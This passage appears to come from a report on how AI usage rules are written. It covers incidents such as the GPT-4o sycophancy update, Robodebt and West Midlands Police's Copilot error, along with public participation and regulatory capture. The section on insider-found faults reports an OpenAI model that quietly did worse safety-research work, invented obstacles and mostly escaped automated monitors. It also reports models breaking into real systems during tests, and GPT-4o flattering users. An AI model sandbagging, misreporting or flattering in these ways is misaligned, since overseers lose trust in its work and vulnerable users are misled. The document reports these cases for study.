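OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 suggests that relying on user feedback can create risks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, during training, the company scores a model's answers using several signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

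Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers, however, thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and didn't specifically report flattery. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded positively.

The company's Model Spec already discouraged flattery, but the company had no procedure to enforce that rule at launch. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no launch test measured flattery. Whoever designed the launch procedure had concentrated on people who would use the model to attack others, and paid less attention to how the model might harm a lonely or confused person who trusted it.

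Users' ratings could not fill that gap. A person who gives one pleasant answer a thumbs-up can't see how months of agreement might affect someone in a crisis. Ratings are also a very limited way to consult users, because they record whether people liked an answer but not why, or what they would want for a vulnerable friend. The testers had more information to judge by because they spent a long time with each new model and knew how it was supposed to behave.

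OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing it on Monday. It later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and to give testers' impressions more weight even when the metrics are good.

### Two benefit scandals

Several institutions shaped the rules behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Parliament passed a strict benefits law, and the tax authority interpreted it harshly, with no allowance for small mistakes. Parents who failed to pay a small part of the childcare fee could have to repay a whole year's benefit. The highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until 2019. The authority also used a model to select applications for closer checks, and the model was more likely to select foreigners because it used Dutch citizenship as an input.

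Parents knew from the start that they had not committed fraud. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented many of them, could see that the cases were alike. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Managers set the memo aside, and parliament did not learn of it until 2020. The national ombudsman also criticised the authority in the summer of 2017. Persistent work by journalists at *Trouw* and *RTL Nieuws* and by two members of parliament finally forced the government to act.

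The case also shows why incident counts are hard to interpret. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody knows exactly when the faulty algorithm entered the process. The harm has no clear end either, since many of the families' children went into foster care. An editor could reasonably record one incident or a separate one for each family.

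Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic instead of machine learning. Benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight. The scheme took someone's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The system would assume an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which the student had truthfully reported no income. The government would then demand money back unless the student could disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

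The royal commission that investigated Robodebt reported in 2023 that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The proposal that went to cabinet ministers left out their advice. Later Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the debts, told senior managers that the department was demanding money people did not owe. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal the ruling and continued to use averaging.

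The government backed down only in November 2019, when it faced a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. They could often tell that the sum was wrong, but most would have needed a lawyer to explain that the method was illegal, while the department had such lawyers from the beginning.

### The match that never took place

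The authorities banned visiting supporters from the November 2025 football match between Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, and Maccabi Tel Aviv. West Midlands Police had supplied intelligence to the local group that advised on safety at the match. The intelligence included a reference to an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that never took place.

On 24 November, the policing minister, Jones (2025), raised media coverage of the intelligence in a letter to the force's chief constable, Craig Guildford. Three days later, the Home Secretary asked the police inspectorate to examine the material quickly, according to HMICFRS's *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). MPs also questioned Guildford, and he repeatedly denied that the force had used AI, as Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports.

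In January 2026 Guildford, the West Midlands police chief, apologised (The Guardian, *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error*, 2026) and told MPs that the false match came from Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant. According to Firstpost, he said he had honestly believed that a Google search was to blame. The force suspended Copilot.

The case shows little about who wrote the force's rules on Copilot. But if Guildford's explanation is true, he probably could not have enforced them, because he did not know that his staff were preparing intelligence with AI, even after MPs had asked. A rule requiring someone to check each fixture against the official results would have caught the mistake quickly.

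The false match was only part of the justification for the ban, so the supporters might have been banned anyway. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), a summary written by a language model, states more simply that the false information led to the ban.

The police had also told MPs that Jewish representatives supported the ban. The force later withdrew the claim because its records contained no such feedback from before the match, although Firstpost adds that some people privately agreed afterwards. Asking to see an organisation's notes can therefore help check whether it consulted the people affected.

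### Faults that only insiders could find

Two cases from 2026 suggest that the people closest to the technology can notice risks that outsiders would probably miss. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that the tests were simulated, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. The owner of one of those systems might have noticed an intruder, but could hardly have worked out that an AI company's test was responsible.

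In November OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff, who were in effect frontline users of the model, saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company's automated monitors mostly missed this. Nobody outside the company could have seen the problem, and an auditor with a list of standard tests would probably have missed it too.

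Even now such a case might not appear in the AI Incident Database, because Atherton and McGregor advise editors to exclude most errors that stay inside testing or private drafts and have no consequences elsewhere. The public knows about both cases because the companies chose to describe them. Other developers may have found similar faults and not disclosed them.

### Who noticed and who was heard

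The table gives the answers for all seven cases.

| | Who wrote or approved the rule | What it left out | Who noticed early | Whose intervention worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot standards | Legal, policy and engineering staff, and the chief ethicist | A ban on romantic talk with children | Safety staff and a senator | Reuters |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI staff who set the launch procedure | A launch test for flattery | Some expert testers | Users after the launch |
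| Dutch childcare benefits | Parliament and the tax authority | Any allowance for small mistakes | Parents, their lawyer and a legal adviser | Journalists and MPs |
| Robodebt | Ministers and senior officials | A lawful way to calculate income | Government lawyers | The Federal Court |
| West Midlands Police | Unclear | An effective check on Copilot's output | Journalists and MPs | MPs |
| Anthropic's security tests | Anthropic's staff | A reliable barrier between the tests and the internet | Insiders | Insiders |
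| OpenAI's safety research | OpenAI's staff | Monitoring that could detect deliberately poor work | Staff using the model | The same staff |

In the first four cases, somebody inside the organisation had raised a concern and the people in charge carried on. Most of these warnings came from lawyers, safety staff and expert testers, the kinds of specialists who help to write rules. The specialists often saw the risk, but more senior people decided that it mattered less than the launch or the savings, so it is misleading to treat executives and their specialists as having a single view.

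These incidents weaken the case that adding another group to the drafting committee will remove a risk. Robodebt's designers already had the legal advice they needed. A claimant on their committee might have made the same point more vividly, but the officials could have ignored the claimant too, as Amsterdam ignored its Participation Council's objections to Smart Check. The cases better support rules about what happens after a warning. For example, an organisation could require managers to answer each serious objection in writing, and let the person who raised it go to the board if the answer is poor.

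The people who forced a change had some power of their own. Reuters could publish, MPs could summon a chief constable, and the Federal Court could declare a debt unlawful. The last two incidents are different because insiders found the fault and their companies were willing to publish it. The findings were embarrassing, but neither finding required the company to withdraw a popular product or repay a large sum.

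### What organisations do after an incident

An organisation that missed a risk can help others by explaining how that happened. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) looked for such explanations among the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. Since 2023, the database's editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as official responses, in which a system's developer or the organisation using it publicly acknowledges what happened.

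Only five of the 163 responses met the definition. (The paper gives the total as 64 in one place, but 163 fits better with its statement that 97% fell short.) Some of the rest were comments companies made because a journalist or regulator had asked. In these, the company often blamed someone else, as Epic blamed its hospital customers over the sepsis model. Others came from victims, campaigners and lawmakers. Even in the five that met the definition, the organisations said they intended to learn but didn't say what they had learned or would do differently.

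OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, which appeared two months later, was much better. In it, OpenAI identified the mistaken decision, explained the reasoning behind it and listed changes. OpenAI was answering complaints from a very large number of its own customers, and few organisations that use AI have the same incentive to be so open.

Richards and colleagues found no sign that a response was more likely when everyone knew who was responsible. One organisation had both built and run the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the system made up 9.4% of the total and 29% of those with a response.

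Most of the incidents with no known culprit involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of a person. In one case, pupils at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of their female classmates. Parents organised meetings and demanded action from the school. A 14-year-old victim started a charity and lobbied in Washington with her mother, and members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. The affected people had a lot of influence in this case, perhaps because their demands targeted an anonymous offender and required little of any large organisation.

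A company's response may also depend on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but began a formal investigation within a month when a later product harmed another organisation. These are only two cases, several years apart, and Richards and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

Among incidents in which a public body used another developer's system and harmed members of the public, the researchers found only one government response. That response came from Detroit's police, who changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Similarly, one court case over Robodebt achieved more than years of complaints.

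The percentages are uncertain because a third of 48 incidents is only 16, and because the editors began tagging responses long after many of the incidents had happened. Some organisations may have investigated thoroughly and changed their rules in private. The study is therefore good evidence that the public rarely learns how an AI rule failed, but weaker evidence that the organisations learned nothing.

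### Why failures can't show who usually gets it right

All seven cases are failures, so they can't show how often any group of authors succeeds. Executives write most AI usage rules, so they would be behind most of the failures even if their rules were no worse than anyone else's. Suppose executives wrote the rules alone at 900 companies and with staff at another 100, and that 1 in 20 sets of rules in each group led to an incident. A database would then contain 45 failures from the first group and 5 from the second, and someone who saw only the database might conclude that rules written by executives alone were nine times as dangerous.

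Looking only at failures can also make warnings seem more reliable than they were. If a company's testers felt uneasy about 20 of its next 100 launches and 2 of those 20 turned out badly, investigators who looked only at the 2 bad launches would find that the testers had been right both times. They would miss the other 18 warnings, which would have delayed harmless products. Listening to the testers might still be worthwhile if the 2 failures were serious enough to outweigh those delays. An inquiry that looks for an ignored warning will usually find one, because somebody in any large organisation has probably warned about almost everything.

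Good rules also leave few traces in public records. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that starts to move dangerously. If a nearby worker cuts the power, the event counts as a near harm and can enter the database. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard worked. The database can therefore show that a worker noticed the risk, but not that an engineer designed a safeguard against it or that a manager insisted on one. This makes executives and developers look worse at catching risks than they are.

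A few failures can still disprove a general claim. Meta's standards show that approval by lawyers, policy staff, engineers and an ethicist doesn't guarantee a sensible rule, and the GPT-4o update shows that favourable user tests don't guarantee a safe product. To find out which group's warnings are usually right, an organisation would have to log every objection to an AI system, including those it rejected, and check a year later what had happened. It would also have to log problems nobody had predicted.

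## When a seat at the table changes the rules and when it does not

Many of the ignored warnings in those incidents came from people who worked for the organisation, so access to the people in charge was not enough. The same may be true of the workshops, hearings and surveys that organisations use to involve outsiders. Participants' influence depends on what they can decide and whether their involvement changes the outcome.

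### What organisations put up for discussion

Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 research articles about AI projects that used participatory methods, and interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, such as how the screen explains the AI's output. Only 8 let them help shape the system's scope or purpose. The number that took advice on the model itself was also 8. Such advice might concern which data the model uses or how high a score must be before it triggers action.

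None of the projects let participants rule out AI. This is partly because the search looked only for AI projects. If a group of patients had persuaded a hospital not to build a model, there would probably have been no article to find.

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, and one interviewee described the approach as "just talk to some of your friends". In 68 projects, researchers asked people for their preferences or values, and in 57 of those they asked only once. Three projects involved community members from beginning to end. One researcher admitted that the team started with the people who were easiest to contact and left out those the system was meant to benefit.

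These teams cared enough about participation to publish articles on it, so ordinary companies probably do less. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 people who develop AI commercially and interviewed 10 of them. The table compares the groups respondents thought their system affected with the groups they had involved.

| | System affects them | Developers involved them |
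|---|---|---|
| People who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

Respondents who expected their system to affect one of these groups were not detectably more likely to involve that group. They mostly consulted typical users (58%), and their most common reasons were to understand people's needs and concerns and to make the product easier to use. Only 11% wanted to give some control to the people the system affected. By contrast, when Kallina and colleagues analysed guidance from 29 organisations, including the OECD and Amnesty International, they found that 26 recommended involvement as a way to redistribute decision-making power.

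The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which usually happen after managers have decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives with its intended users or the people it would affect. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but found that management cared about those risks only because they could cause bad publicity.

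The sample was mostly male and British, and 99 of the 130 respondents came from a website that pays people to take part in research. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who already favoured it. If so, the figures make the industry look better than it is. They also concern the design of AI products rather than the rules for using them, but design limits what those rules can cover. A hospital can write a rule about when nurses should ignore an alert, but it can't easily write one about data that the supplier never collected.

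Some managers apparently want consultation to produce a particular result. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews in 2022 and early 2023 with nine people from commercial AI companies and three outside experts. One interviewee recalled a project whose team had to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants. One of Kallina and colleagues' interviewees described similar pressure. Two anecdotes can't show how common this is, but they suggest that publishing what participants said before managers respond to it would be a simple safeguard.

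### Allegheny, Detroit and Oakland

Public bodies leave more records than companies do. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena analysed 22 documents about three American cases: Allegheny County's child-welfare screening tool, facial recognition in Detroit, and Oakland's law on surveillance technology. The documents include contracts, evaluations, laws, annual reports and, for each case, at least one text by a community group. They looked at whose voices appeared and where, what words officials used for people's contributions, how officials justified their decisions, and which known objections were missing.

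They argue that agencies fall into a "legibility trap". An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it decides in advance what to record, such as the number of meetings, attendance and the main themes of feedback. A request for clearer privacy notices fits these categories easily, but an objection to using the system at all does not, so it tends to drop out of the record. On this theory, a more skilful chairperson makes little difference, because the agency chose the categories before anyone arrived.

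#### Allegheny County

In its published FAQ, the county calls community engagement a priority and mentions six meetings about the project, three of them early meetings with "key external stakeholders". A separate evaluation lists those the county consulted: the department's own staff and managers, service providers, advocacy groups, charitable foundations and a family court judge. The families whom the tool scores do not appear as participants in any of the documents, and organisations that serve families in effect took their place.

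At the meetings, people asked whether the tool would collect or share new data about families, and the presenters said it used only data the county already held. The documents do not discuss whether it is fair to treat signs of poverty as signs of danger to a child. The county's ethical review focused on accuracy and found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument.

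According to Pandey and Saxena, affected families did raise the objection about poverty in a separate study, published in 2019. Rhema Vaithianathan, who had helped develop the county's tool, co-authored that study, so the families' doubts reached somebody close to the project, though apparently only after the tool was in use. The official documents don't mention these doubts. The advocacy groups at the earlier meetings may also have spoken for families, but the documents don't show whether they did.

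#### Detroit

Detroit signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without consulting the public or the city council. The police connected the technology to Project Green Light, a program in which businesses send them live camera footage. By September 2020, when the council had to vote on extending the contract, civil rights groups had organised against it at one hearing after another.

Tawana Petty, a campaigner, told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. James Tate, a council member, explained his vote by saying that crime victims wanted "any and all tools" that might bring justice. The council extended the contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council had turned a claim about racial injustice into one preference to weigh against another.

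Their reading of Tate's remark is fair, but voters elect a council to weigh competing claims. Tate may have understood Petty and disagreed. The evidence is also too thin to support the theory, because it comes from a local radio station's report of the meeting rather than the council's own minutes. The stronger complaint is about timing. The city had already held the contract for three years, so the council was deciding whether to take a tool away from the police rather than whether to give them one.

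The campaigners did win an ordinance, which the council passed in 2021. It requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city adopts new surveillance technology, but it makes an exception for "exigent circumstances". The police decide what counts as exigent, and the council can approve the exception in a closed session. Petty predicted that the police would extend such exceptions repeatedly. The exception is a weakness in the law, but Pandey and Saxena don't report whether the police have used it as Petty predicted.

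#### Oakland

Oakland set up its Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after residents campaigned against a surveillance centre at the city's port. Under a later law, the police and other departments need the council's approval to acquire surveillance technology, and the commission must review each proposal first. The council may approve a proposal only after considering the commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties will be protected. By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed similar laws.

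Pandey and Saxena credit Oakland's partial success to four conditions:

- The law created the power to refuse before any particular proposal came up.
- The commission is independent of the police.
- The city has to justify the technology, so residents don't have to prove that it is harmful.
- The city must report every year on the technology it uses.

The commission can only make a recommendation, which the council must consider but may reject. This is still consultation on Arnstein's ladder, though officials cannot skip it or postpone it until after the purchase.

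In practice the commission struggled to get information. A lawsuit reported in 2021 alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had broken the law by withholding documents the commission had asked for. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff to press departments for answers. A right to review proposals is worth much less when reviewers have to work in their spare time and without the relevant documents.

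#### What documents can't show

Documents can expose a false claim of consultation, as they did with West Midlands Police, but they are a poor guide to how much influence the people consulted had. An official may drop a feature because of an informal conversation that the minutes don't record. A strongly worded law can also achieve little. Pandey and Saxena's case for Oakland rests mainly on the wording of its law, and they don't name any purchase that the commission stopped or altered.

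The method also requires judgment about what is missing. Both researchers coded all the documents and settled their differences by discussion, but they didn't measure how often they agreed. All three places had organised opponents, which most places lack.

Amsterdam is a partial counterexample to the legibility trap. The city accurately recorded the Participation Council's objection about democratic control and carried on with Smart Check anyway. The Council lacked the power to make the city stop, so better records would not have helped it much.

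### When companies ask the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public write the principles for training a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, or constitution. The company's staff had written the existing constitution, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

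For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, sex, income and region. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and, after casting 30 votes, could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.

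Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and gave each statement a score:

score = share of group A that agreed × share of group B that agreed

If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would score 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The statement would fail because the cut-off was about 0.72, even though roughly three quarters of all participants supported it. This scoring gave a large minority something close to a veto, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. It protected only minorities that voted as a bloc, so wheelchair users scattered across both groups would have had no such protection.

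About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people, and more often described what the AI should do rather than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. To test for social bias, they asked questions that don't contain enough information to answer and checked whether the models fell back on stereotypes. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large difference for disability. The two models were about equally good at general knowledge and mathematics. In conversations designed to provoke harmful answers, human raters slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's constitution. Its lead of 22 Elo points means it would win about 53% of comparisons,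 and was only just statistically significant.

The public's model also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model did, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot rather than one that agreed with them, and a company that inferred the public's wishes from opinion polls would have missed this.

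The experiment shows that public input can change how a model behaves without making it less capable. It doesn't show that public authorship caused the fall in bias, because Anthropic's staff could have written the same sentences about impartiality and disability. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how closely the model followed each principle, a gap *C3AI* (2025) also points out. The researchers also made many of the important decisions themselves. They excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, because earlier trials with such people had produced poor data. They chose the 21 statements that started the voting, reworded the winning statements, and set the length of the public's constitution to match Anthropic's. When two principles conflicted, the model had to choose between them.

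#### What OpenAI accepted and refused

OpenAI's 2025 consultation concerned rules for products that people were already using. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. All had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language. Participants never reviewed the Model Spec, so OpenAI had to infer rule changes from their rankings.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the responses into proposed changes to its Model Spec. A researcher read the responses and drafted proposals. Separately, an AI model looked for disagreements with the Model Spec, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rules closer to the participants' rankings. The researcher noticed, and the automated method missed, that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But the automated method can handle far more responses. OpenAI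 acknowledges that heavy automation could make the process seem less legitimate, because people may find it harder to understand.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), an article from a company that sells access to AI models, describes the results. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content on any subject for a broad or unspecified audience. It refused to allow more closely tailored political content, because someone could use it to target individual voters on a large scale. Many participants also wanted the models to write erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that decision pending more research.

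The change OpenAI accepted clarified an existing principle, while the proposals it rejected or postponed would have loosened its restrictions. The company had said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec's order of priority, so participants had the most influence over the rules with the least at stake.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for refusing. Participants judged one answer at a time, and a single persuasive letter to a single voter looks harmless. The danger comes from sending a million of them, which one example doesn't show. But OpenAI had chosen that format, and it could have explained the danger to the participants and asked them again. Both decisions also kept the rules stricter than many participants wanted, so a company that overrules the public isn't necessarily putting its profits first.

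OpenAI has since tried to learn more about people's reasons. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that pairs disputed prompts with the criteria people use to judge the answers. The dataset should help the company understand what participants want, but it gives participants no more power to insist on it.

Meta has consulted thousands of people through forums run with Stanford University. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, admires the scale of these forums but argues that they produce abstract opinions and that people with little at stake can drown out those most at risk. One question was whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots. Answers to such a general question could hardly have revealed that Meta's standards allowed romantic conversations with children, because somebody outside the company would have had to read the standards to learn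 that.

#### Expert councils

Companies seem more comfortable consulting experts than the public. Groves and colleagues' interviewees most often mentioned consulting outsiders who were generally specialists, usually about a product's design or usability. Experts need less explanation and can spot technical mistakes, but the company normally chooses them and can ignore them.

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, has both followed its AI ethics board's advice and gone against it. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 most of the board voted against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Shortly afterwards, following a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced it would develop such drones to stop attacks on schools. Within days it had paused the project and nine board members had resigned.

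The board's formal powers were the same in both cases. In 2019 it advised Axon to hold back from a controversial feature, and Axon probably lost little by doing so. In 2022 its advice contradicted a plan the chief executive had publicly championed. The members' remaining leverage was their reputation, since a company that appoints well-known critics looks bad when they leave. They could use that leverage only once, by resigning, and less prominent advisers would have had hardly any. A council has more lasting influence if it can publish its advice and the company has to reply.

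### Is consultation better than nothing?

Companies and researchers have practical reasons to consult people without sharing the decision. Consultation is quick and can reach many more people than a committee can. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees said that participation often meant two hours of people's time, but this was "better than nothing". Another worked on a system that allocated resources within a minute or two, too quickly for anyone to vote on each decision. A general-purpose chatbot may affect almost anyone, and no committee could represent them all.

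A good survey can show an organisation what people prefer better than a small council can. But asking more people doesn't give any of them more influence. If OpenAI had surveyed a million people, its staff would still have chosen the prompts and made the final decision.

The need for speed is rarely a reason to exclude participants, because organisations usually have months to write rules that must work quickly once in force. People who allocate resources in a minute or two follow a rule written in advance, which participants could have helped write. Emergencies are an exception. An organisation can let managers act at once and require a review soon afterwards, provided that the managers don't also decide what counts as an emergency.

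Consultation can also be worse than nothing. It takes up participants' time and may help an organisation justify a decision it had already made. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees parodied the attitude as "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning in Detroit. Pandey and Saxena argue that asking people to speak and never properly answering them is a harm in itself. That seems right for people who have to relive a painful experience at every hearing, but less persuasive for someone who spends half an hour ranking chatbot answers.

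Organisations usually have options between a two-hour workshop and full control by the participants. An organisation that has the resources only for a workshop can still hold it before fixing the purpose, show people the draft rule, and tell them afterwards what it rejected and why. OpenAI explained its rejections, apparently at little cost.

### What went with real changes

Early involvement matters because people can't easily change a decision that an organisation has already paid for. Oakland's commission sees a proposal before the council votes, while Detroit's residents were arguing about a three-year-old contract. But being early isn't enough. Allegheny County held three of its meetings early but, as far as the documents show, didn't invite the families to them, and Amsterdam's Participation Council gave its advice more than a year before the pilot.

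Legal force makes an organisation listen when it would rather not. Politico's journalists could take their employer to arbitration because they had a contract, and Oakland's council can't lawfully skip its commission's review. The law also affects companies' priorities. Only 28% of Kallina and colleagues' respondents said they involved people partly to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked this as their second most important reason. Two of Groves and colleagues' interviewees suggested copying the American rules for medical devices, which they said require companies to involve patients. The wording of such a law matters, as Detroit's exception for exigent circumstances shows.

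Participants also need information. The removal of age from Amsterdam's model is one of the clearest cases of an advisory body changing a system, and it depended on the list of variables. Oakland's commission had a stronger legal position but allegedly couldn't get the papers it needed. OpenAI's participants saw examples of answers rather than the rules behind them, so they could not ask the company to delete a specific sentence from the rules.

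Finally, someone needs time to use the information. The Norwegian metalworkers had their union's researchers, but Oakland's nine volunteers had no comparable help. A city could keep its commissioners from depending on the departments they review by paying them from a central fund, as Gujarat did with its auditors. Inside a company, the simplest approach is to count work on the AI rules as part of a nurse's or caseworker's paid hours and have someone cover their shift.

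These cases can't show how much each feature contributes, because the features tend to occur together and nobody has varied them one at a time. A union that can win a contract can usually also demand documents and pay someone to read them. Residents who are organised enough to win a law like Oakland's might have influenced the council without it. An employer with many sites could find out more by giving some staff committees only a seat and others a seat, paid hours and full access to suppliers' documents, then counting how many of each committee's proposals reach the final rules.

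## How interested parties take over rule-writing

People who stand to gain or lose from AI usage rules have a reason to influence any committee that can change them. A supplier may want a rule that makes its product easier to sell, and a profession may want one that protects its members' work. Most research on regulatory capture concerns governments and the industries they regulate, but much of it applies to a hospital or council writing its own rules.

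### Why small groups tend to win

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation. He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation by offering politicians votes and money, and that the regulation mainly benefits the industry. Many people had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Stigler's explanation depends on how much each person has at stake.

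Suppose five companies sell AI tools that screen benefit claims, and a government proposes to make them pay for independent tests. The tests would cost each company £4 million a year, or £20 million in total. They would prevent errors that cost two million claimants an average of £15 a year each, or £30 million in total. The rule would leave society £10 million a year better off. But a company that spent £1 million lobbying against the rule would still be £3 million ahead in the first year if the government dropped it. A claimant who took an afternoon off work to speak at a hearing would probably lose more than £15 in wages.

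If each claimant gave £3, they would have £6 million, more than the five companies' lobbying budgets combined. But claimants would benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they contributed, so many would give nothing. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese notes that the economist Mancur Olson had described this problem six years before Stigler. Voters who don't keep track of a policy also can't punish the politicians who supported it.

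Stigler's main example was the American system of quotas on imported oil, which added at least $5 billion a year to what buyers paid. By his figures, $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. But the existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner, so they preferred quotas.

His statistical evidence was weaker. He expected large occupations to win licensing laws earlier because they had more votes, and occupations concentrated in cities to do so because they could organise more easily. He tested both ideas on 11 occupations. Nine of the 22 results were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected, but he admitted that the results as a whole were "not robust".

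His list of licensed occupations included doctors, nurses and lawyers, who now use AI in frontline work. A professional body that helped write a hospital's AI rules might reserve a task for its members even if a less qualified colleague could do it safely with software. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related point about government, warning that AI threatens the interests of many established groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry.

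### Capture through information and outlook

An interested group can also influence a rule by supplying the facts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who know they don't understand the technology and ask the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. A council buying its first welfare model is in a similar position if only the supplier's staff can explain the error rates.

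Rule-writers may also come to share an industry's outlook because they have similar backgrounds, move in the same circles or admire the people who run the companies. Researchers call this cultural capture. It is hard to detect because the rule-writers may sincerely believe they are serving the public.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 comments on 40 US government consultations about AI for signs of capture through information, in which businesses use technical evidence to dominate a consultation. Business comments contained less evidence than other comments of the same length, whereas this kind of capture should have led them to contain more. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more legal sources.

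This is good evidence against one version of the theory, but companies can also influence officials in private meetings, which leave no public comment to analyse. Public comments may also have little effect on rules. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which agencies made no change to the binding text in about two thirds of their references to public comments.

### Telling capture from ordinary influence

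In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) think people are far too quick to call a rule captured just because an industry benefits from it. Almost every rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. They compare the mistake to convicting a son of his father's murder because the two had argued a few days earlier, which is a reason to suspect him but not proof that he did it.

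Carpenter and Moss say that a convincing claim of capture needs three things:

1. An account of what the public interest required, specific enough that somebody could show it to be wrong.
2. Evidence that the rule moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest.
3. Evidence that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

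In the example of the benefit-screening tools, the first piece of evidence for capture is the estimate that testing would save £10 million a year overall. The second would be a government decision to drop the tests. The third might be letters in which the companies asked for the change and concealed what they knew about errors. If the government had dropped the tests because it had no staff to supervise them, the companies would have benefited without capturing the rule.

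The first requirement is the hardest to meet, since people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking for it in laws that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. An organisation could similarly look to its legal duties and stated purpose. For example, a hospital's AI rules should serve its patients, so a rule that saves doctors time but leaves patients worse off would be suspect.

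The third requirement will miss some real cases, because people rarely write down that they mean to harm the public. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think false accusations are currently more common than missed cases. They also argue that unions and activist groups, not only companies, can capture a rule if they value something, such as safety, more than the public does.

Capture is also a matter of degree. A weakly captured rule does less good than it could but is still better than no rule, while a strongly captured one does more harm than good. In their conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter write that most regulation is probably weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. This matters because people who complain of capture often want to abolish a rule when it would be better to repair it.

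### What policy experts have seen

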